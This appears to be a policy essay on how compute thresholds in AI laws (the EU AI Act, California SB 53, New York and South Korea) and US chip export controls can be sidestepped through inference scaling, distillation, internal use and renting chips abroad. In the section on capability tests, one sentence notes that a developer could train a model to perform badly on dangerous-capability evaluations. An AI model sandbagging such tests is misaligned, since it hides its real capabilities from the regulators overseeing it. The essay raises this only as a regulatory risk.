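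Inference during training can produce a permanently better model. A developer lets a model reason at length about problems with checkable answers, keeps the best solutions, and trains a new model on them. The new model can then give answers of similar quality with less reasoning, and the developer can repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through many possible moves, and then learned to predict the results of that search. After 40 days its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best human players.

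A threshold can count this kind of inference, because the developer performs it before release and knows how much compute it used. The EU's threshold does count it, according to Ord, but the resulting duties apply only once the developer puts the model on the European market. A company could therefore improve a model internally for some time without anyone outside knowing.

It is uncertain how far language models can improve by repeating the process. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version of the essay, Ord (2025) wrote that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use it successfully for language models, which he thought should give pause. He also softened his view of thresholds, saying that inference scaling "complicated" them but that he saw no need to abandon them. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference, so he thought they were still likely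 to be the most capable.

### A threshold that depends on use

If a training threshold also counted inference at deployment, whether the law covered a model would depend on how it was used. Suppose a bank and a research laboratory run identical copies of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. The bank uses its copy for short replies, while the laboratory gives its copy 1,000 times as much compute per problem. Under the conversion Pistillo and Villalobos propose, the laboratory's copy would count as a 10²⁶ model and the bank's would not. Ord objects that training thresholds were meant to identify dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of them.

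Such a rule would also be hard to apply in advance, because developers often cannot know how much inference their customers will use. A developer that publishes its model's parameters also cannot control or observe that use. The law would have to place duties on users or hold developers responsible for how strangers run their models.

One way around this is to regulate what the developer makes possible instead of what each user does. Ord suggests keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training prepares them for long reasoning. Whether a model qualifies would depend on how its developer trained it, although someone would have to decide how much preparation counts. Caparelli Piochi proposes in *The Inference Gap* that developers declare the largest amount of reasoning a customer can request in a single call and test the model for dangerous abilities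 at that setting.

A limit per call works less well for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. Caparelli Piochi notes that one task can involve hundreds of calls, so an agent could stay below the limit on every call and still use an enormous amount of compute. Testing a complete agent with a generous budget would give better information, but the regulator would then be judging capability directly and using training compute only to decide which models to test.

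### The cost of each answer

Extra training uses compute once, while extra inference uses it for every answer. Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are 10¹² parameters, 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Training it takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, below a threshold of 10²⁶, and each answer takes 2 × 10¹⁵. The developer wants the performance that ten times as much training would bring, but that much training would exceed the threshold.

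A developer that trains the larger model crosses the threshold. It also pays about three times as much for each answer, because a compute-efficient model with ten times the training compute has roughly three times as many parameters. If it keeps the smaller model, Ord's rule of thumb implies that it needs 27 times as much inference compute to match the larger one.

| Option | Training operations | Operations per answer |
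|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, ordinary answers | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Smaller model, extended reasoning | 6 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Larger model, ordinary answers | 6 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The larger model takes 5.4 × 10²⁶ more operations to train but almost 5 × 10¹⁶ fewer for each answer, so it uses less compute overall after about 11 billion answers. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would reach that number in less than four months. The previous section used *r* for the cost of replacing one dollar of counted compute. If an operation costs the same in training and inference, *r* is below 1 for a model that gives fewer than 11 billion answers and above 1 for one that gives more.

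Recurring costs therefore discourage a popular service from replacing training with inference for every question, but they discourage selective use much less. If only 1 per cent of questions need extended reasoning, the smaller model averages 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per answer, less than half as many as the larger model, and it uses less compute however many questions it answers. Somebody who needs help with a single dangerous project has even less reason to care about the cost of serving millions of people. Ord added this point in his revised essay, noting that such a person could reach the necessary performance with a wider range of models.

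Commercial pressure has mostly pushed developers towards more training. Training a small model on far more text than is Chinchilla-optimal raises the initial cost but lowers the cost of each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that about 16 times more training compute could reduce inference costs by a factor of five without loss of performance. A developer that had already made this trade in full could reverse it to stay below a threshold, by training a larger model on less text and accepting a higher cost per answer. In 2023 they thought developers could not save training compute this way, because models already used close to the minimum. The option has since become more relevant. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that models have been shrinking relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size by about 42 per cent a year.

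### Evidence from reasoning models

Ruiloba Portilla also tested how far inference compute can replace training compute in newer models, matching public test results with estimates of training compute. He did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement based on training thresholds and would benefit from a finding that thresholds still work. On the graduate-level science test, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations scored 70 per cent with 111,300 tokens of output, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

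He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for one order less training, in line with the 2023 estimate. His token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a model with less training is usually smaller and uses fewer operations per token. If the smaller models had a third as many parameters, 14 times the tokens would take only four or five times the compute. On this test, replacing training with inference may have required less additional inference compute than he suggests.

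His evidence on the limits of substitution is more reassuring for regulators. Gains from more reasoning levelled off on every benchmark and in every period he examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at the same number of tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger of two OpenAI models gained about five times as much from each increase in reasoning as the smaller one, which had a ninth of the training compute. The smaller model gained more on some easier tests. A developer that stays below a threshold would therefore find it hardest to catch up on difficult problems, which are probably what worries regulators most.

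Newer models could usually reason for longer before their scores stopped rising, so the limits are not fixed. Ruiloba Portilla's data also leave out repeated sampling with automatic checks, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings. He is less confident about inference during training. The cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes it much cheaper to generate reasoning for other models to learn from. But public data cannot show whether developers are repeating the cycle of generating reasoning and training on it, as AlphaGo Zero did with its games.

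DeepSeek's R1 shows how hard it is to attribute a model's performance to one substitute. Caparelli Piochi cites it as an example of inference compensating for less training, because it matched the reported results of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. But o1 also reasons at length, so extended inference alone cannot explain why R1 matched it. Better training methods must have contributed, and perhaps distillation did too. Epoch AI says that V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, had learned partly from an earlier version of R1. DeepSeek also had limited access to advanced chips, so it had a strong reason to economise on training regardless of European law.

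OpenAI made a similar shift with far more computing power available. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

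## How laws redrew the definition of a covered model, 2025–2026

In mid-2025, officials and legislators began to address these substitutes. The European Commission specified which operations count toward a model's training compute, and California's new law counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. Other measures used the developer's revenue or the finished model's capabilities as criteria. Each change closed some gaps and opened others, but public evidence that any company has moved its spending into the new gaps is still lacking.

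### Which models count as general-purpose

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models that can do a wide range of tasks. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offered a numerical test, two weeks before the rules began to apply. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The provider must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The heavier safety duties still begin at 10²⁵ operations.

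Developers typically use about 10²³ operations to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²², according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of the small models on which it had based the draft figure were unrepresentative, because academic or non-profit groups had built them purely for research.

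The compute threshold is only an indication. A model that exceeds it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and an unusually versatile model still counts as general-purpose if it falls below the threshold. In one of the Commission's examples, a model that transcribes speech is not general-purpose even though its training used 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. Models built only to play chess, simulate the weather or generate music also fall outside the category.

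Specialised models are also exempt from the safety duties, however much compute their developers use, because the 10²⁵ threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission gives no biological example, but a model that works only with protein sequences would seem to be exempt for the same reason as the weather model. The American order of 2023 instead gave such models a threshold a thousand times lower than its general one.

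A company that sells a chatbot gains little from the exemption, because to qualify it would have to give up the versatility its customers pay for. Most developers of specialised models would have built them without the exemption, so growth in the number of these models would not by itself show that companies were replacing general models to avoid the rules. Better evidence would be a company that split a general model into several narrow ones after the rules took effect, but no such case is publicly known.

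### What goes into the total

Under the Commission's general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the operations for all 100. It must also count the compute that went into any existing model whose parameters it reuses. A developer therefore cannot train a model just below the threshold, enlarge it with a second run and count only the second run.

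The developer also cannot restart the count by renaming a model after further training. The Commission considers a model to begin with its large pre-training run and treats everything the provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. A provider that releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and later adds 12 per cent more will cross the threshold and have to notify the Commission.

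Providers need not count the compute they use for safety tests, failed experiments, or research that helps only by teaching their staff. They can also leave out compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since nobody can reliably tell such data from other public text. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, but competitors could then train on the data too.

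The exemption for distillation leaves more room for substitution. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 8 × 10²⁴ to produce a student. The student's total excludes the teacher's training, so it falls below 10²⁵. The developer would presumably have to count the operations used to generate private training examples with the teacher, but these are usually a small part of the compute. The Commission adopted neither of the remedies Pistillo and Villalobos had proposed, although it can still designate a student whose capabilities match the most advanced models.

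Providers can also exclude the compute used to train reward models. A provider could therefore lower its official total by shifting compute from the main model to a better reward model.

The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30 per cent, so a model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ could have a true figure of up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold. Providers must use their best judgement and record their assumptions, so they cannot simply report the lowest defensible number. But a model's reported figure may still fall just under the threshold because of the estimation method used.

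### The one-third rule for modified models

Many European companies modify other developers' models instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, such a company normally becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the rule applies only to these outside companies and that the original developer cannot use it to split one model into several.

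The Commission chose a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would have covered companies that made only small changes to large models. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*).

If a company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost roughly $2.3 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. A company that exceeds the cutoff when modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the safety duties, so it has a much stronger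 reason to stay just below the cutoff.

The one-third threshold is high. The Commission justified it by saying that a modification of this size should change a model significantly, in ways its original developer could not foresee. Yet OpenAI probably turned GPT-4o into the reasoning model o1 with less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. An outside company that did the same to a published model would produce a far more capable system and still be well under the threshold. The Commission could still treat that company as a provider, because the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or risk, but a company that relied on the threshold would not expect this.

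The rule also leaves a gap when one company modifies another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and another modifies it using a further 2.5 × 10²⁴. Together they used 1.05 × 10²⁵, more than the threshold for systemic risk. But the original developer never reached that threshold, and the modifier used only 31 per cent of the original compute, so based on compute alone, neither has to notify the Commission.

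The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might currently meet the one-third criterion and called it "primarily forward-looking". Most companies that stay below the threshold are therefore doing what they would have done without it. To show avoidance, a researcher would need evidence that a company planned a larger modification and cut it back, and no such evidence has become public.

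### The 10²⁶ line in California, New York and South Korea

A year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California enacted a milder law, SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law covers "frontier models", meaning broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Unlike SB 1047, it sets no minimum training cost, so its threshold will not rise as computing becomes cheaper.

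Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model* that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning has therefore built a frontier model. It would not have if only pre-training counted, as Heim and Koessler had recommended. Compute that customers use after release still doesn't count.

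Developers have only a modest reason to stay below California's threshold, because complying with the law costs little compared with a frontier training run. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The largest must also publish a safety framework, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

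A greater problem for the law is that developers may no longer need 10²⁶ operations to train a highly capable model. If Sam McCandlish's account of Anthropic's 2026 models is right, most of them, including some of the company's most capable, were not frontier models under SB 53.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. It would have covered many student models that the European count leaves out, though a developer could have avoided the rule by spending just under $5 million on distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended Act on 27 March 2026. Rijo, citing the law firm Cooley, reports that it uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and revenue test as California. His short description mentions no separate rule for distilled models, but the clause may still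 have survived. The Act takes effect only in January 2027, so companies have had little reason to respond to it yet.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the government set by decree. The European threshold is a tenth as high, at 10²⁵, and covers many more models. By June 2025, according to Rijo, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵, from 12 developers.

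### Tests of the firm

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a firm-level test, as does the framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 and later turned into a draft federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

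One argument for a revenue test is that a written safety framework costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so it makes sense to require it of companies that can afford it. Another is that a company can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or from training to inference, without changing its revenue. If it sells access to a model that reasons at length, its revenue also reflects some of the inference compute that a training threshold doesn't count.

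Earning less is also an expensive way to avoid regulation. A company with revenue of $1 billion would have to give up half of it to get below California's limit. A company with $505 million might delay a contract until January, but it would avoid some paperwork for only a year. Moving the model to a subsidiary with little revenue would not help, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. The leading developers earn many times the limit, and there is no public example of a smaller developer holding its revenue down.

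The more important gap is for companies that spend heavily before they earn anything. A start-up with no revenue might spend $900 million of its investors' money on research in a year. If half went on compute at Heim and Koessler's price, the start-up could buy about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, six times California's threshold. In California it would face the basic duties but not those for large developers. Anthropic's spending test is meant for this kind of company, but this one would fall $100 million short of it.

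Both of Anthropic's measures would also require deciding what counts as AI. California uses a company's gross revenue, which is already in its accounts. A search or software company would have to work out how much of its revenue comes "from AI" when AI is one feature among many. It could also try to book some of its research spending as ordinary product development. Westover and Sheffield met the same relabelling problem in defining work on capabilities.

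SB 53 and Anthropic's framework add a test of the company to a compute threshold for its models. This test can exempt companies that the threshold would cover, but it cannot bring in others, so a rich company whose models all stay below the threshold remains uncovered. To prevent substitution between kinds of compute, a legislature would have to let revenue or spending alone bring a company under the law.

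### Tests of capability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order contains no compute threshold. It tells officials to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for that definition.

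A capability test measures the capability that worries the government, so developers cannot avoid the test by producing that capability in a different way. It would cover a small distilled model that is good at breaking into computers, but not a huge model that is bad at it. But regulators cannot apply the test before training begins, as they can with a compute threshold.

Secrecy makes it harder to aim for a result just below the threshold. Nvidia could design the H20 to finish 1.3 per cent under a published limit, but an AI developer doesn't know the NSA's threshold. It can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and officials may share their assessments with developers. A company that submitted several versions could learn roughly where the threshold was. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that the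 secrecy undermines public trust because it is unclear who will learn the evaluation results. The secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether models cluster just below the threshold.

The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking falls outside it. The result also depends on how much inference the testers allow, because a model that fails on one attempt may succeed given a hundred. A developer could also train a model to perform badly on such tests, a danger Heim and Koessler raised earlier.

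Developers have little reason to go to such trouble over this order, because taking part is voluntary. Developers that take part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. It is therefore a poor test of whether capability thresholds cause substitution.

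European law lets a provider whose model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP present benchmark results to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safety measures have removed the risk, because the law already requires those measures for risky models. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time, so as these improve, more models above the threshold may qualify for an exemption. The exemption does not address dangerous models below the threshold.

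### Models kept for internal use

A company can also avoid the AI Act's duties by keeping a powerful model to itself, because they begin only once a model is on the European market. Ord had pointed out this gap. The Commission's guidelines narrow it by treating a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

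An unreleased model that handles a company's customer complaints would probably meet this description. The case is less clear for an unreleased teacher model used only to train a student model for sale. The teacher's work is arguably essential to the product, but the Act's definition also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission says such questions need case-by-case assessment. If the exclusion applies, a developer could combine it with the distillation exemption, so that neither the large private teacher nor the small public student would reach the threshold for safety duties.

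Ansari cites legal research that finds only narrow exceptions for internal use in the Act, but thinks it has not been worked out how the duties would apply to inference inside a company. California deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months, but developers below the revenue line have no such duty.

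Anthropic's draft bill would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, according to a statement by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, that the blogger thezvi reproduces. The blogger is critical of the bill as a whole but calls this power "a big improvement", because its absence was "a huge hole" in earlier rules. Baker Botts says the court could act only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured.

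Companies hold models back for many ordinary reasons, such as unfinished tests or the cost of serving customers, so an unreleased model does not prove that a company is avoiding these rules. Nobody has publicly shown that a company kept a model internal to escape them.

### Who can change the line

The instruments also differ in how easily the authorities can update them:

| Instrument | Quantity | Line | Stages counted | Inference | Who can change it |
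|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: general-purpose model | Training compute and type of output | 10²³ | Operations that directly update parameters | Not counted after release | Commission |
| AI Act: systemic risk | Cumulative training compute | 10²⁵ | Pre-training, post-training, private synthetic data | Counted when it produces private training data | Commission, by delegated act |
| EU guidelines: modified model | Modifier's share of original compute | One third | The modifier's training | Not counted after release | Commission |
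| California SB 53 | Training compute; revenue for the heaviest duties | 10²⁶; $500m | Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Not counted after release | State legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Training compute and revenue | 10²⁶; $500m | Training | Not counted after release | State legislature |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Cumulative training compute | 10²⁶ | Training | Not counted after release | Government, by decree |
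| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Model size, plus AI revenue or research spending | $500m or $1bn for the firm | Research spending at any stage | Sales of it count as revenue | Congress, if enacted |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability | Classified | None; officials test the model | Depends on the test | NSA director |

The AI Act empowers the Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act. In an internal note from early 2026, the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which could have reduced the law's reliance on compute. The AI Act Service Desk still listed the threshold as 10²⁵ in July. The Commission can revise the guidelines more easily because they are not binding,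 but in October Rijo was still describing the July 2025 version.

Enforcement may reveal more about how companies respond. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In late August it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, and it was still reviewing their replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It did not name the companies, and the requests do not mean that any of them broke the law. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate a model's compute before its main training run and record how they did so. Those records could show whether a developer had planned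 a larger run and cut it back to stay below the threshold.

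## Chip export rules after the H20, 2025–2026

American limits on chip exports to China changed several times in 2025 and 2026. The US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, then relented. It later refused to allow sales of a newer chip, then offered licences for an older one that was nearly seven times as fast as the H20. Few of those faster chips reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government kept them out. Chinese companies could also lawfully get computing power by renting American chips in data centres abroad or buying chips made in China.

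### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 stayed below the 2023 thresholds, so in April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on that chip. But later that year it announced that it would approve sales in limited quantities, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). By December, Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another chip Nvidia had weakened for China. The bans were ostensibly meant to promote Chinese alternatives.

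Nvidia also wanted to sell Chinese customers chips from its newer Blackwell generation. In November 2025 President Trump turned down the B30A, a Blackwell chip meant for China. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there instead if it paid the government a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200, released in 2024, is an H100 with more and faster memory.

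| | H20 | H200 | B30A (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Hopper | Hopper | Blackwell |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | About 30,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 4,000 |
| Most tokens per second, 70-billion-parameter model, one user | 57 | 69 | 57 |
| Intended market | China | Worldwide | China |
| US decision | Licence needed from April 2025, then limited approvals | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 | Refused, November 2025 |

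TPP exaggerates the difference between the H200 and the B30A because it uses a chip's best score in any number format. The B30A, a Blackwell chip, calculates about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, while the H200, a Hopper chip, cannot calculate in 4 bits. With 8-bit numbers, the B30A would score about 20,000, only a quarter more than the H200. The Institute for Progress knew of no leading company that benefited from the 4-bit speed when training large models.

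A buyer can also make up for slower chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress estimated that a Chinese developer could match an American training cluster for about 50 per cent more money using H200s, or 20 per cent more using B30As. Refusing to export the B30A therefore made a large cluster more expensive but still possible. To limit China's total computing power, the US government also had to limit the number of chips China could buy.

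### The conditions of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), filed on 13 January and effective two days later, limited the number of chips that could be exported. It did not exempt any chip from the licence requirement. Officials had previously presumed against granting licences for advanced chips, but they would now consider applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

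The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Based on AMD's published speeds, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The bureau thus seems to have set both thresholds just above an existing product, much as it based the earlier ones on the A100.

The bureau did not explain why it added memory bandwidth, but the reason may have been that the H20's fast memory made it good at inference despite its slow arithmetic. With a TPP threshold alone, a chip maker could likewise have paired the H200's arithmetic with the memory of the fastest Blackwell chips, about 8,000 GB/s. In the table's example, such a chip could generate up to 114 tokens per second, compared with a maximum of 93 at the new threshold.

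The definition of bandwidth counts memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so a maker cannot lower the bandwidth figure by moving memory elsewhere on the circuit board. Memory that the chip reaches over its links to other chips counts as link bandwidth instead. Applicants must report link bandwidth, but it has no threshold. A maker could try to use this gap by putting memory behind those links, but officials can still refuse the licence.

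Further conditions address chips designed only for China. The bureau's summary of the rule limits the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States at publication. An applicant must also show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will not exceed half the total sent to American customers since the product's launch. The applicant must also explain any change to the chip's specifications.

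Because this rule caps a chip's exports to China at half its American sales, a maker can't sell a chip only in China. It would have to sell two in the United States for every one it exported. To sell 300,000 in China, it would first need American buyers for 600,000 chips that it had deliberately made slower than the ones they could already buy. The discount needed to attract them could easily cost more than the Chinese sales would earn. The rule therefore makes it much less profitable to design a chip to fall just below a threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20.

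The conditions apply only to chips that need a licence. A chip below the 2023 thresholds still doesn't need one unless the government specifically requires it, as it did for the H20.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites researchers who estimated that the cap would allow just under a million H200s. That implies American sales of nearly two million. The cap can rise only if American customers buy more H200s, and Tang and Tran note that American data centres are already retiring them.

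### Licences and deliveries

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. But on 14 July 2026, six months after the rule, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His remark covered both mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

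By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese officials approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30, and told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. In August Beijing began approving H200 imports case by case. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. Each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

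Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, though this total may include chips other than the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November, the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said that China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

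Reuters reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kessler had said that hardly any chips had reached Hong Kong by mid-July, so nearly all 600,000 would have had to arrive after that. Dividing the whole $2.4 billion among 600,000 chips gives $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

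American thresholds do not explain why Chinese companies received so few H200s in 2026, because Washington had licensed far more than Beijing let in. If the shortage led companies to buy from Huawei instead, the immediate cause was Chinese import policy, although Beijing's wish to be independent of American suppliers is partly a response to earlier American controls.

### Renting chips abroad

The October 2023 US rules restricted exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this included the Chinese customers of a foreign data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

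Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to new data centres that supplied computing power to China. The timing and location fit that explanation, but import statistics do not show who uses the chips, and some of them served American and local companies. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations reports that in late 2025 he saw no evidence of a large AI cluster abroad that a Chinese company owned and ran itself. This would be expected if Chinese companies were responding to the rules, which stopped them from owning advanced chips abroad but appeared to let them rent.

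On 19 November 2026 the United States restricted renting as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies to chips already installed. A data centre that starts renting them to such customers needs a licence, and one that was already doing so had 90 days to obtain one. An owner can switch a chip from one customer to another without moving it, so a control that applied only at the border would not have covered such a switch.

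The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 750 H100s or H200s. Running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, a cluster of this size would need about four and a half months to perform the 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations behind DeepSeek's R1, and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The threshold therefore blocks the largest training runs but allows the training of a capable smaller model.

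To stop companies from dividing their work among sites, the rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. It counts unlinked centres separately. A Chinese company that rented 11 million TPP at each of ten unlinked centres would have the equivalent of nearly 7,000 H200s. It could not easily train one large model across them, but it could use them to answer customers' questions or generate reasoning for reinforcement learning, since each answer can be produced independently. Tang and Tran had described this problem in February. Experts they consulted thought that a regulator might have to set the threshold ten times lower to catch work split ten ways, and that detecting such splits could require closer monitoring of ordinary customers.

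The rule exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which can also train a language model. A company must file with the bureau before relying on the exemption, but a false description of the chips' use would be hard to detect from outside.

The bureau also claims that its 2023 rule had already prohibited this kind of renting. If so, Chinese companies had been breaking the rule instead of using a gap in it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past rentals "contestable". They are hard to reconcile with its earlier advice and with its support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives has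 passed the bill, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access itself where this posed a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Until it becomes law, a court might find that the November rule exceeds the bureau's powers.

The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when an American company will use them. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have foreign factories make advanced chips.

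### How much computing power comes from each source

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 varied widely. McGuire lists a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 AI chips for all of China, and a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 for Huawei from people familiar with the company's plans. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make enough processor dies for far more chips, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit it to between 200,000 and 300,000. Some of those dies came from an earlier stock made in Taiwan, so the number of finished chips is a poor measure of what Chinese factories can produce.

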